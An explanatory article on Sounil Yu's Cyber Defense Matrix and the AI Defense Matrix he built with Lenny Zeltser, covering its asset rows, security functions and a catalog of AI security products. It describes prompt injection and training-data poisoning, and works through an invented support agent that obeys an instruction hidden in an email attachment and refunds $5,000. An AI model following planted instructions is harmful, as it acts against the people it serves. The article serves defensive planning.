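# Sounil Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix applied to AI security and AI security products

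## The Cyber Defense Matrix and how it shows gaps

Sounil Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix is a grid for sorting the work and products that secure an organisation's computer systems. The five rows are the kinds of things to secure, such as devices and data, and the five columns are the activities that secure them, such as preventing attacks and recovering from them. Every security product should fit in one of the 25 cells, and an empty cell is worth investigating. Security teams use the grid to compare products and plan their spending, and investors use it to look for products that nobody sells yet. In 2026, Yu and the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published a companion grid for AI systems, the AI Defense Matrix.

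Sounil Yu, who created the original matrix, is a former chief security scientist at Bank of America and a co-founder of Knostic, which sells security for AI systems. RSA Conference's profile *Sounil Yu* lists him as Knostic's Chief AI Officer, while *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (Virginia Business, 2025) calls him its chief technology officer.

### A store without aisles

The matrix came out of Yu's job at the bank. Yu (2022) recalls in the blog post *The Cyber Defense Matrix* that he met hundreds of security startups to work out what each one offered and whether the bank needed it. Every vendor had its own jargon, and he could not tell how the products related to each other or to the bank's needs.

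On his website, Cyber Defense Matrix, Yu compares the security market to a grocery store with no aisles. Someone shopping for Thanksgiving dinner finds all the food in one heap, and can neither find the ingredients nor compare two brands of the same thing. Yu (2022), in his book *Cyber Defense Matrix*, adds that if the store has run out of something, the shopper has to dig through the entire heap to be sure. This last problem matters most for finding gaps, because shelves would let the shopper see at a glance what is missing.

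### Five assets and five functions

The columns come from the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls them functions. Identify covers listing assets, finding their weaknesses and working out what an attacker might be after. Protect covers preventing attacks or limiting their effect, for instance by patching software or controlling access. Detect covers noticing an attack. Respond covers removing the intruder and assessing the damage, and Recover covers returning to normal work and recording the lessons.

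The columns are ordered around what Yu calls the "boom", a US military term for the explosion of a roadside bomb. Identify and Protect come before the boom, and Detect, Respond and Recover come after it. If a house is built of flammable wood, the wood is a weakness, which belongs under Identify, and treating it belongs under Protect. A fire in the house is an event, which belongs under Detect, and putting it out belongs under Respond.

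The rows are the asset classes. Devices are computers, phones, servers and similar machines, together with their operating systems. Networks are the connections and the traffic on them (the routers themselves count as devices). Data is content, whether stored or in transit, and Users are the people and their identities. Yu limits Applications to software that the organisation writes or maintains itself. A bought program such as Adobe Acrobat belongs with the device it runs on, because a security team finds and fixes its flaws by scanning and patching the machine.

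Yu places each product in only one cell. A network firewall goes where Networks meets Protect, since its main job is to control access to the network. Yu disregards second-order effects, such as the protection a firewall gives to the devices and data behind it, because there is no end to them. He treats the words "helps", "supports" and "enables" as signs that a vendor is describing a second-order effect.

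Data backup belongs where Data meets Recover. It can look like Protect because the copy is made before anything goes wrong, but the copy is used only after something does. Its nearest equivalent for devices, replacing an infected machine with a clean one, is also recovery. A product's location doesn't determine its row. A web application firewall sits on the network but belongs in the Applications row because it protects applications. Yu admits that he constantly finds products that seem to break the rule, and that he is often tempted to put them in several cells.

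The table gives example product categories for each cell, taken from the map in Yu's book. A dash marks a cell where the map lists nothing.

| | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Asset management, vulnerability scanners | Antivirus | Endpoint detection | Endpoint forensics | – |
| Applications | Code testing | Web application firewalls | Application intrusion detection | – | – |
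| Networks | Network vulnerability scanners | Firewalls | Traffic analysis | Network forensics | – |
| Data | Discovery and classification | Encryption, data loss prevention | Data leak discovery | Breach response | Backup |
| Users | Phishing simulations | Security training | User behaviour analytics | – | – |

Yu offers the map as a sample, so a dash is weak evidence that no such product exists. Elsewhere in the book, he places some services that absorb floods of hostile traffic under Respond for applications. Still, all six dashes are in the last two columns.

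### Technology on the left, people on the right

Yu's "dependency continuum" runs along the bottom of the grid and may explain the pattern. It shows how much each function relies on technology, people and process (the procedures an organisation follows). Reliance on technology is high under Identify and falls towards Recover, while reliance on people rises and reliance on process stays level.

At one end, Yu's example is that software can list a company's machines faster and more accurately than an employee can by hand. At the other, he says it takes human expertise to understand what drives a disloyal insider or to handle a complicated recovery. Yu argues in his book that people are needed after the boom because defenders then face human opponents who are deliberately trying to get round the technology, and only people can keep retuning the filters and rules to catch them. Alarms also produce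 so many false positives that few teams want a machine to act on every alarm.

Some practitioners dispute the curves and think technology plays a larger part on the right. Yu replies that the evidence he has seen supports him, citing a 2017 paper by Barry Strauch on the ironies of automation, and he invites evidence to the contrary. But part of the pattern follows from his definitions. Once an alarm is reliable enough for a machine to act on it alone, with a predictable result, he usually counts the action as Protect. He even classes intrusion detection systems as Protect, despite their name, because they only log suspicious traffic and a person has to decide what it means. Technology can therefore hardly take over Detect and Respond, because much of the work it takes over is then counted as Protect.

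### What an empty cell means

If the continuum is roughly right, an empty cell has at least two possible explanations. A product may be missing, or people may be doing the work.

Yu's example of a missing inventory is the first sort. An organisation that keeps lists of its devices, applications, networks and users, but not its data, can see the gap when it fills in the grid, and software exists to close it. The cell where Users meets Respond is closer to the second. When an employee turns out to be a real threat, Yu says the response is to remove that person from the organisation, which often means that physical security escorts them out and takes back the company's devices. A software vendor has little to sell there. The position of an empty cell therefore gives a first guess at how to fill it. Towards the left, a product can probably do it, while towards the right the work may fall to people,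 so it makes sense to find out who does it before looking for a product.

Not every real gap needs filling. Yu writes that most organisations cannot afford a product in each cell, so the matrix is meant to help them choose which cells to leave with less coverage. Sometimes the needs of the business rule out a control. For example, a commodity trading firm that makes its money on speed may refuse any control that slows its network, however useful.

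A gap in the whole market is a different matter from a gap in one organisation's defences, and here Yu gives three causes:

- Vendors sell narrow products, so that one covers a need and leaves the neighbouring need alone.
- Buyers recognise a need, and some have built their own tools for it, but nobody sells a product, perhaps because too few customers would pay.
- Nobody has noticed the need at all, usually because the technology that creates it is new.

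Yu says the matrix can uncover the first two but not the third. It reveals gaps by comparison. For example, companies can easily buy tools that classify data by importance, but Yu found few that rank devices or users the same way. If a capability is missing from every row, there is nothing to compare it with. This limit matters when the assets are AI systems, because much of the technology is new.

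Yu's own account gives encouraging but incomplete evidence that gaps in the grid predict demand. In 2020 and 2021 he tried the method on real investments with YL Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs young Israeli security companies. He reports that it revealed gaps and possible ways to fill them, and that the feedback was good, but when his book came out it was too early to say whether the startups would succeed.

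### Merging mental models

Yu later described the thinking behind the grid in a series of undated posts on Knostic's site. He signed the first three, and the fourth has the by-line "Admin". In *Merging Mental Models Part 1*, Yu makes only modest claims about prediction, writing that he finds "gaps in the present" that point towards future needs.

*Merging Mental Models Part 2* describes the core of the method. Most mental models are lists, which tend to grow as people add a new category for each awkward case, until only experts can follow the whole. Yu recommends adding a second dimension instead, a separate list that answers a different question but is logically connected enough to the first that the two can be crossed. Crossing five assets with five functions gives 25 combinations from only ten labels, and some of them will be categories that nobody had thought to name.

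Yu explains how the lists fit together by comparing them to parts of a sentence. The functions are verbs and the assets are their objects, as in "identify devices" or "protect data". A third list, of people, technology and process, supplies the question words. For the "identify devices" cell, one can ask who is responsible for identifying devices, what technology identifies them, and when, where and how the work happens. Three questions for each of the 25 cells make 75 in total. Yu thinks these questions cover most of what NIST now calls Govern, the function added in version 2.0 of its framework, so he has not given Govern a column in the original matrix, although the AI grid has one.

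In *Merging Mental Models Part 3*, Yu applies the same method within a single cell, the one for protecting networks. He divides it using the OSI model, which network engineers have long used to separate communication into seven layers, from the physical cable up to the application. There could be a firewall at each layer. The first commercial firewalls of the early 1990s worked at layer 3, which routes traffic between networks. Someone with the combined model could have foreseen firewalls at the other layers, including the layer 7 products that arrived once web applications had spread.

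Yu tells this example with hindsight. He warns that many of the possibilities a merged model produces will be impractical or unnecessary, and that demand may take a long time to appear, if it ever does. Demand for the layer 7 firewall, for example, came only with the web. The method is good at producing candidates, but deciding which of them matter takes other evidence about attacks and what buyers will pay for.

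### Layers of data, and AI that overshares

The other rows might have layers too, as networks do. Knostic's *Merging Mental Models Part 4* applies this idea to data, using the well-known pyramid of data, information, knowledge and wisdom, in which each level adds context to the one below. For example, the number 32 is data, 32℉ is information, "it's freezing" is knowledge, and the advice to wear a jacket is wisdom. Each of the five functions can apply at each level, which splits the single cell for protecting data into four.

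Knostic asks what it would mean to protect knowledge, as distinct from data. It suggests that the answer gets clearer as technology moves up the pyramid, which it links to progress in artificial intelligence. The post contains no conclusion about language models or about who should have access to what knowledge.

Knostic's products do address that problem, and describing them requires some AI terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it is given, called the prompt. On its own, a model has no access to a company's internal files. With retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer.

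The arrangement is useful, but it can expose information to employees that they shouldn't have, which the industry calls oversharing. CTech's *Knostic* page mentions bonuses, sales revenue and merger plans as content at risk. Knostic sells "need-to-know" controls to prevent oversharing, and National Security Institute's profile *Sounil Yu* describes the product as tailoring a model's answers to each employee's context.

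The pyramid suits this product well, though the post doesn't state the connection. File permissions protect individual documents, near the bottom of the pyramid. A model that reads several harmless documents might infer something none of them contains, such as an upcoming merger, and no file permission covers that inference. Knostic lists such "inference risks" alongside oversharing. The company has a commercial interest in framing the problem this way, but the problem exists with or without its product.

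An agent is a system in which a language model chooses its next steps and carries them out with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. In a prompt injection attack on an agent or another system built on a language model, someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user.

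This fits awkwardly into the original five rows. The planted text is data. The model is software, which Yu's rules put under Applications if the company built it and Devices if it bought it. The agent works through an account with permissions, much as an employee does, but the Users row is for people. In Black Hat MEA's *Bringing clarity to chaos*, an interview for a 2025 conference, Yu named AI among the areas he hoped to bring into the matrix. The grid he and Zeltser published the following year has eight separate rows for AI.

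## The AI Defense Matrix: eight AI assets and six functions

The AI Defense Matrix crosses eight kinds of AI asset with six security functions, giving 48 cells. It covers only the defence of AI systems, which the industry calls "security for AI". Products that use AI to defend ordinary systems ("AI for security") stay in Yu's original grid.

Zeltser, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says the idea came from RSAC 2026, a large security trade show. Vendors kept telling him that they secured AI or that they used AI for security, sometimes in the same sentence. By the end of a day he could not tell which pitches matched the controls he needed. He and Yu then agreed to separate the two kinds of product. An email filter that uses a language model to spot phishing goes in the original grid with older filters, because it does the same job. A filter that removes planted instructions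 from text before an AI agent reads it goes in the AI grid, because it protects a new kind of asset.

Zeltser and Yu note on the grid's website, *The AI Defense Matrix*, that most security products now contain some AI. If that were enough to qualify, the new grid would include nearly the whole security market. Zeltser writes in *Making Sense of Security for AI* that the existing frameworks for AI security each cover one part of the work. For example, one names the components to protect, and another ranks the risks to applications. He wanted a single view of all the assets, like the one Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix had given for ordinary security.

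### Two tests for a row

An asset gets its own row only if defending it requires AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. If ordinary security handles it well, it belongs in the original Cyber Defense Matrix. In borderline cases, two assets share a row if the same team defends both with the same tools.

An inference server, the machine that runs a model and returns its answers, passes the first test. Securing one means checking where the model files came from and isolating the memory of the server's graphics chips. Zeltser and Yu argue that standard hardening for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many servers, misses these risks entirely. The graphics chips themselves fail the test and stay in the original grid.

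The May 2026 version of the site, also titled *The AI Defense Matrix*, lists the candidates that Zeltser and Yu rejected. "Human using AI" failed the first test because existing tools and habits for managing employees extend to their use of AI. "Model registries and AI BOM" failed the second. A registry is a store of models, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) records the components of an AI system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. The teams and tools that manage registries and AIBOMs overlap with those that manage the models themselves, so Zeltser and Yu put both in the AI Model row.

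The second test also put models that a company runs itself in the same row as models it rents from a provider. This is less convincing. For models the company runs, the site recommends protecting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), putting a firewall in front of the model and scanning the model's bill of materials. For rented models, it recommends evaluating the provider, reading the model's documentation and staying on a fixed version. The two lists have nothing in common, although Zeltser and Yu maintain that the concerns and tools overlap enough for one row.

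### The eight rows

Several rows refer to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server provides the tools, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. For example, Zeltser runs an MCP server that lets an AI assistant look up the matrix's contents. Another recurring term, "system prompt", means the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types anything.

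The table uses the current row names. The second column gives the asset class in Yu's original grid that each row comes from, and the last two columns give one typical risk and a control for it.

| Row | Original class | Contents | Typical risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Workload Platforms | Devices | Servers that train and run models, platforms for vector databases (which search text by meaning) | A tampered model file runs hostile code when a server loads it | Check the origin of model files before loading |
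| AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | Devices | AI coding tools and software for running agents, with plugins, system prompts and MCP clients | An employee installs a malicious plugin | Allow only approved plugins |
| AI-Generated Code | Applications | Code that AI tools write, including apps that skip the usual checks | The code depends on a package that the model invented | Scan for invented packages |
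| AI Traffic | Networks | Paths for prompts, tool calls and model downloads, and the gateways that steer them | Confidential text goes to an unapproved AI service | Inspect and block outgoing traffic at an AI gateway |
| AI Model | Data | Weights, registries, bills of materials, rented models | A thief copies the weights | Restrict access to the weights |
| Training Data | Data | Datasets for training and later adjustment | An attacker plants examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Check datasets for poisoning |
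| Runtime AI Data | Data | Prompts, retrieved documents, agent memory, interaction history | Prompt injection | Filter text before it reaches the model |
| AI Agent Identities | Users | Agents as account holders, with credentials, permissions and delegations | An agent has more access than its task needs | Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials |

If a model writes code that calls for a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name, and the next person to run the code downloads it. An ordinary code scanner may miss the problem because it looks for known kinds of flaws.

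Some differences from ordinary data show up only after an attack. A company can restore a damaged database from a backup, but a model trained on poisoned data keeps what it learned even after the company cleans the data. The Recover cell for Training Data therefore includes retraining the model as well as restoring a clean copy of the dataset. Text planted in agent memory can outlast the model, because the company may keep the memory when it replaces the model.

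The added Govern column covers decisions about policy and ownership, such as which AI services employees may use and how long an agent may keep its memories. Zeltser and Yu advise organisations to start there. Govern may matter more in this grid than in the old one, because a company that rents a model cannot patch it and has to rely heavily on its choice of provider. The AI Model row lists choosing a provider under Govern and includes choosing a provider again under Recover.

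The row names have changed as the grid developed. According to the site's change log, "GPUs, Containers, Isolates, Unikernels" became AI-Workload Platforms because generic computing hardware and software failed the first test. "Agents" became AI Agent Identities, and the row's scope widened to include credentials and delegations. Two rows have changed names again since June 2026, so older material, including the July 2026 figures for the product catalog, uses the names "AI Orchestration Tools" and "AI Gateways and Routers".

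Renaming AI Gateways and Routers to AI Traffic fixes a confusion. A gateway is mainly a control, and under the old name the row's Protect cell contained AI gateways, so the same thing was both the asset and its protection. The new name is also closer to Yu's Networks row, which leaves out the routers themselves. Gateways still belong to the renamed row, but as part of the system that carries the traffic.

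### A support agent in the grid

Zeltser and Yu tell organisations to mark each cell as covered, partial or absent. The example below uses an invented company whose AI agent answers customers' questions by email. The agent searches internal documents for relevant passages and can call two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The company rents the model from an outside provider.

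| Cell | Control in the grid | What the company has | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model, Govern | Provider evaluation | A review of the provider's security before signing | Covered |
| Runtime AI Data, Identify | Inventory of sources and overshared content | A list of the folders the agent searches, but no check for content that customers shouldn't see | Partial |
| Runtime AI Data, Protect | Prompt-injection defence | A filter on customers' emails, but not on their attachments | Partial |
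| AI Traffic, Protect | MCP gateway that limits tool use | A gateway that permits only the two approved tools | Covered |
| AI Coding and Orchestration Tools, Detect | Agent anomaly detection | A log of the agent's actions, which nobody reads | Partial |
| AI Agent Identities, Protect | Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials | A permanent account that can refund any amount | Absent |
| AI Agent Identities, Respond | Credential revocation | No way to cut off the agent without also stopping the billing software, which shares its account | Absent |
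| Runtime AI Data, Recover | Rebuilding the search index | A tested procedure for rebuilding it from the original documents | Covered |

The inventory of overshared content is the easiest cell to overlook, because the company already knows which folders the agent reads and may mistake that list for a complete inventory. To complete the cell, someone has to ask the agent questions that a customer might ask and record what it reveals. For example, if one folder holds a memo about the largest discount staff may offer, any customer who asks the right question might learn the amount.

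Suppose a fraudster sends an attachment with a hidden instruction to refund $5,000. The filter doesn't check attachments, so the instruction reaches the model. The gateway lets the call through because the refund tool is approved, and the account has no limit, so the money goes out. The log records the refund, but nobody is reading the log.

Three rows contribute to the loss, and different teams probably look after them. The cheapest fix may be a refund limit enforced on the agent's own account, because it works even when the filter fails. That fix isn't apparent from the marks alone, because the grid has no ranking of cells or arrows between them, and Zeltser and Yu leave priorities to each organisation. Someone still has to trace how an attack would move from row to row.

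### Risks from other frameworks

The site maps the rows to nine other frameworks, so a team already using one of them can find its place in the grid. One of them is the LLM Top 10, a list of the main security risks in applications built on large language models, published by the software security non-profit OWASP. Its first entry is prompt injection, which Zeltser and Yu place in two rows. Runtime AI Data contains the planted text, while AI Coding and Orchestration Tools contains the system prompt and plugins that the text is meant to subvert. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for an AI system with more power to act than it needs, goes mainly under AI Agent Identities. The support agent's power to issue unlimited refunds is an example.

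Zeltser and Yu write that each OWASP risk maps to one or two rows, but their table puts supply-chain risk in three (AI-Workload Platforms, AI Model, and Training Data). The same attack can hit several assets, so risks don't map one-to-one to assets. The OWASP list also changes between editions. In May 2026, the matrix's *Framework Alignment* file mixed labels from two editions, so unsafe handling of a model's output appeared under two numbers. The June version of the site corrected this.

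NIST IR 8596 is a draft guide to applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The AI Defense Matrix corresponds to the first of these areas. The second belongs in Yu's original grid, and the third presumably does too when the target is an ordinary system.

The draft names components that organisations should protect, and Zeltser and Yu assign each to a row. Training data and models fit easily, while hardware belongs in the original Cyber Defense Matrix. The draft doesn't explicitly name AI-generated code, so the AI-Generated Code row has no counterpart there. A company that took its list of assets from the draft alone could miss that code.

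NIST has not finished the guide. It took comments on the preliminary draft until January 30, 2026, and held a workshop that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes. NIST (2026) then scheduled three working sessions for April and May, one of them partly about agents. In mid-November 2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name reflects NIST's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". The mapping may need revision when the next draft appears, particularly for agents.

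### Doubts about the sorting

Zeltser told SANS readers that he and Yu are "not certain we grouped these eight asset classes the right way", and they have good reason to doubt the grouping. Zeltser asked security leaders to complete a survey and said the answers would shape the next revision.

The first test for a row is loose, since an AI-specific "consideration" is enough to pass it. Zeltser and Yu also apply it unevenly. They rejected a row for the AI tools that employees use because the controls resemble traditional ones, even though AI-aware products exist to stop data leaking from those tools. Yet they kept the AI-Generated Code row, although its main products are AI-aware versions of traditional code scanners. The matrix now also covers some employee tools, because the renamed AI Coding and Orchestration Tools row includes coding tools on employees' own devices.

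Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, says that survey respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. This also raises a question about the test. Those tools may well miss AI-specific attacks, in which case the test still holds, but the finding is a reason to ask what the existing tools fail to catch in each row.

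Agents pose a different difficulty because each one falls in two rows. Zeltser and Yu treat an agent as software under AI Coding and Orchestration Tools and as an account holder under AI Agent Identities. This is reasonable in principle. An employee and her laptop are also separate assets in the original grid, and the people who check an agent's plugins may have nothing to do with the people who issue its credentials.

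Under Detect, the software row has "agent anomaly detection" and the identity row has "agent behavioral monitoring", and a single product could easily do both. Yu's rule of one cell per product would put it in only one of them. The AI Defense Matrix has no such rule, and vendors may map a product to every cell it addresses, so two filled cells can represent one tool.

Prompt-injection testing, which tries planted instructions on a system to see whether they work, is in the wrong column by Yu's own definitions. The data file for *The AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) lists it under Detect in the orchestration row, but the original grid uses Detect for noticing attacks and Identify for finding weaknesses. A test before launch finds a weakness, much as a vulnerability scanner does. Code scanning has also moved, from Identify in Yu's map to Protect in the AI grid, which puts the search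 for insecure patterns under Detect.

This could mislead a company that relies on the marks. If it tests its agents every month but cannot detect a live attack, it could still mark the Detect cell as partly covered. Moving the tests to Identify would leave only anomaly detection in the Detect cell, and the company would see that it had none.

Three cells contain only generic measures. For AI-Workload Platforms, Respond lists "Generic container IR" (incident response for ordinary packaged software) and Recover lists "Generic platform restore". For what is now AI Traffic, Recover lists "Generic network failover" (a switch to a backup connection). By the first test, anything that ordinary security handles well belongs in the original grid, but the test applies to whole rows, and a row can pass because of its other cells. For example, a company may need special knowledge to secure an inference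 server but still be able to rebuild it like any other server.

If no AI security product covers a generic cell, that isn't a gap in the market, because in the grid that work belongs to ordinary tools. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) similarly advises buyers to rely on their own staff, written procedures and existing recovery tools for AI incidents in general.

Calling incident response "generic" may still be too confident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants about the particular challenges of AI incidents. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines for incident response, collecting evidence, and clarifying who is responsible among a model's developers, deployers and users. For example, a team investigating a compromised inference server might restore it in an hour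 and still need the model's developer to confirm that nobody had altered the weights.

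## Where AI security products cluster and where they are missing

Yu and Zeltser's AI Defense Matrix Catalog lists products that protect AI systems and maps each one to cells of the grid. By Zeltser's count, it had 239 products in July 2026. Almost half protect runtime AI data, meaning the prompts, documents and memory that pass through a working AI system. Only nine help a company respond to an attack on its AI, and only two help it recover.

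### What gets into the catalog

A product qualifies if it defends AI systems and customers can use it now, as a finished release or in a public preview. Zeltser writes that he and Yu use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. They also accept contributions from the security community. Such a check can confirm that a vendor has documented a feature, but not that the feature stops attacks. It probably also misses some very young products. Zeltser has found promising startups whose websites have no product pages yet, and others that share their documentation only after a sales call.

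Vendors use the label "AI security" loosely, so their products need careful sorting. Zeltser's main test is which asset a product protects. A network intrusion detector that uses a language model to sort its alarms still protects an ordinary network, so it stays in Yu's original grid. A code scanner qualifies as AI security if it targets AI-generated code. General governance software doesn't qualify, because it manages risk across a whole business rather than defending a specific AI asset.

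Zeltser also suggests asking what the buyer would get. Some offerings are a single setting in a larger platform, such as one that sends a model's output through another company's safety filter. That may still be the right control, but the buyer should judge the whole platform. Other offerings exist only in press releases, and for these Zeltser advises asking for a delivery date, documentation and customers to talk to. A company may also already own the product under another name, because established vendors keep adding AI features to software their customers have licensed for years.

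Each mapping of a product to a cell is a coverage claim, and the catalog records how central that coverage is to the product's purpose. According to Zeltser, about a third of the claims are "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning the product supports the area but has a different main purpose.

### More than 800 claims

Most products in the catalog cover three or more cells, and only 16 cover just one, so there are far more claims than products. The table gives the figures Zeltser published in July 2026, with the row names used then. Its two halves count the same claims in different ways, and each shows only the largest categories.

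| Row | Claims | Function | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI Data | 244 | Protect | 312 |
| AI Orchestration Tools | 212 | Detect | 302 |
| AI Agent Identities | 142 | Identify | 202 |
| AI Model | 116 | | |

Identify, Protect and Detect together have 816 claims, or 3.4 per product, not counting any for Govern, Respond or Recover. Without the secondary and adjacent claims, the average would still be more than two per product, so Yu's old rule of one cell per product would not fit this market even if applied only to what products were built to do.

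The four rows in the table add up to 714 claims, which leaves at least 102 for the other four rows, which cover platforms, AI-generated code, AI traffic and training data. The Runtime AI Data row alone has more claims than the catalog has products, because a filter that blocks a hostile prompt usually also raises an alert, and the catalog counts that as both Protect and Detect.

These numbers don't measure quality or need. A cell with 50 poor products looks better served than a cell with one excellent product, and a cell may be crowded only because its products are easy to build.

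### The four crowded groups

Zeltser sorts the products in the crowded cells into four groups. The example of the invented support agent, which paid a fraudster $5,000 because of an instruction hidden in an email attachment, helps show how they work.

Runtime guardrails are the largest group. They filter what enters and leaves a model, remove sensitive data and flag policy violations, much as a web application firewall does for a website. A guardrail would try to catch the hidden instruction before the model read it. Zeltser tells buyers to ask where the product inspects traffic, what data leaves the company, and what happens when the vendor's service goes down. During an outage, an application that depends on an outside filter must either stop working or run unfiltered. Although there are many guardrail products, the problem may not be close to solved. Zeltser quotes Frank Wang, who writes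 the newsletter Frankly Speaking, as saying that the industry hasn't "even fully figured out what guardrails we should be enforcing".

Agent identity products manage the accounts that agents use. Such a product could have given the support agent its own account with narrow permissions, so that the company could shut the agent off without stopping its billing software. SailPoint and Saviynt, which already sold identity management for employees, have extended their products to agents, and dozens of startups compete with them. Delegation is the difficult part, because if one agent has handed a task to another, the second may keep working with the first's authority after the first is suspended. Zeltser therefore suggests asking what happens to delegations in progress when a company revokes an agent's credentials.

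Model scanning products check model files for tampering, attack models to find their weaknesses, and list which models run where. Such test attacks might have shown before launch that the agent's model would obey text in an attachment. Zeltser asks whether the buyer's team can turn these products' findings into fixes. A company that rents its model can't repair it, so the company would have to add a filter or remove some of the agent's powers.

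The last group secures the software around an agent, including its plugins and the MCP servers that supply its tools. These products show what an agent is connected to, restrict what it can call, and look for agents acting outside their scope. The support agent's refund would be hard for them to catch, because issuing refunds was part of its job. A product would need to detect that this refund didn't match any order.

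### Established vendors and startups

Zeltser attributes the difference between the rows to how closely each asset resembles an older one. Because AI-generated code is still code, companies that already scanned code, such as Checkmarx, Snyk and Semgrep, now scan it too. BigID and Cyera have extended their products to training data, and the cloud security companies Wiz and Tenable have extended theirs to AI platforms. This leaves less room for startups in those three rows.

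Prompts, agent software, models and agent identities are less like what companies secured before. Startups such as Lakera and Astrix Security compete with large firms such as Palo Alto Networks and Okta to secure them, and no group of vendors dominates the market. Zeltser groups the row now called AI Traffic with neither these assets nor the more familiar ones.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Zeltser describes agents as a new kind of account holder in "the familiar discipline of identity management", yet that row is also contested. The number of possible customers probably matters too. Any company that uses a language model has prompts to protect, but far fewer train models and have training data to defend.

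Even in the contested rows, many startups don't stay independent for long. Other companies have already bought the makers of more than one in ten products in the catalog. The CyberWire reported that Cato Networks, a network security company, acquired Aim Security. Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February 2026 to add protection for AI agents and the people who work with them, according to TechIntelPro's *Proofpoint Acquires Acuvity for Agentic AI Security* (2026). Zeltser advises buyers to check in advance what their contract says about a change of ownership and how they would get their data out.

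Funding figures from Mike Privette, who tracks cybersecurity investment, are consistent with this. AI security made up 9% of the industry's funding deals but only 3% of the money, so its average deal was about a third of the industry average. Privette calls the pattern absorption because established vendors are taking over the work, as they did in cloud security.

It is less clear what the percentages cover. Zeltser says they cover three years and include both products that use AI for security and products that secure AI. Resilient Cyber's *2025 Cybersecurity Macroeconomic Retrospective*, which introduces an interview with Privette, applies them to "true standalone AI Security companies". If Zeltser's description is right, the kind of product in the catalog received less than 3%. Either way, the figures would leave out what large vendors spend adding AI protection to their own products.

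Some startups still raise large sums on their own. In September 2026, The CyberWire reported a $100 million round for HiddenLayer, with Microsoft's venture fund among the investors. HiddenLayer plans to spend part of the money on protecting agents while they run, already a crowded part of the grid.

### Respond, Recover and Govern

More than a quarter of the grid's 48 cells have no product. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for response and recovery products and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label.

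The few real products show what tools for AI incidents might look like. Some contain a misbehaving agent by suspending its identity. Rubrik Agent Cloud can reverse an agent's actions. Hirundo markets machine unlearning as a way to recover a damaged model. This technique tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Zeltser attributes the gap to Yu's dependency continuum, in which reliance on people grows from Identify to Recover. The continuum predicts few claims under Respond and Recover, but it fits the other counts badly. Yu puts the heaviest reliance on technology under Identify, yet Identify has about a third fewer claims than Protect. Detect has almost as many claims as Protect, although it should depend more on people. The counts fall sharply after Detect, whereas reliance on people changes gradually along Yu's continuum.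 Something besides the need for people must be shaping the market.

How products are sorted may account for part of the drop. The grid lists "session termination" and "AI traffic blocking" under Respond. But if a guardrail detects an attack and immediately ends the session, someone mapping it could reasonably put that action under Protect, as Yu usually does with automatic actions in his original grid. Some products that respond to attacks may therefore appear only under Protect and Detect.

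Zeltser gives three reasons why the Govern column has few products. Governing AI mostly means human decisions and oversight, which software can't replace. The field is also young, and more products may come. Finally, the catalog's entry rule excludes general governance software. A company may well use such software to record who owns each AI system and which uses the company permits, so the small number of products listed is poor evidence that buyers lack tools for governing AI.

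### Whether to build a product or assign a person

Zeltser tells buyers who need coverage in an empty cell to write a procedure and put a named person in charge of it rather than wait for a product. On the grid's website, Zeltser and Yu tell vendors to treat thinly covered cells as opportunities for new products. Both pieces of advice can be sound, because a company that might be attacked next month needs someone who knows what to do, even if a vendor spends the next two years building a tool to take over part of that person's work.

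They do conflict if the cell is empty because only people can do the work, or because ordinary tools already do it. Ordinary tools are enough for the grid's three generic cells. But more than a quarter of the 48 cells are empty, which is at least 13, so at least ten of the empty cells need something specific to AI.

Even there, a new product may be unnecessary. Under Respond and Recover, the grid includes undoing an AI tool's changes to a program, restoring a clean copy of a dataset, and revoking an agent's credentials. Developers can already undo changes with version control, backup tools can restore a dataset, and many identity systems can revoke a credential.

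Ordinary tools are not enough for other tasks. Restoring a dataset doesn't remove what a model learned from the poisoned copy, and revoking an agent's credentials doesn't undo the hundred changes it already made across four systems. Hirundo's product is aimed at the first problem and Rubrik's at the second. Vendors are more likely to find an opportunity where ordinary tools fail than where a cell of the matrix is empty.

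That still doesn't show enough customers would pay. The promised products Zeltser and Yu found suggest several vendors expect demand, but issuing a press release costs much less than building a working product. Because the catalog excludes anything customers can't yet use, some of these cells could fill quickly if the vendors deliver.

### How other market studies compare

In *The Convergence of AI and Data Security*, Lawrence Pingree, an analyst at the research firm SACR, counts "well over 100 vendors" selling AI or agent security. He evaluates 15 in detail and says most of the others address only a narrow part of the problem.

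This is compatible with Zeltser's finding that most products cover three or more cells, because a guardrail that finds sensitive prompts, filters them and raises alarms covers three cells while dealing with one kind of asset. Pingree agrees with Zeltser that the market is consolidating. He expects separate tools to merge into what he calls Unified Agentic Defense Platforms, which would combine control over data, identities and running agents. If he is right, the average product in the catalog will cover more cells, and buyers will have fewer vendors to choose from.

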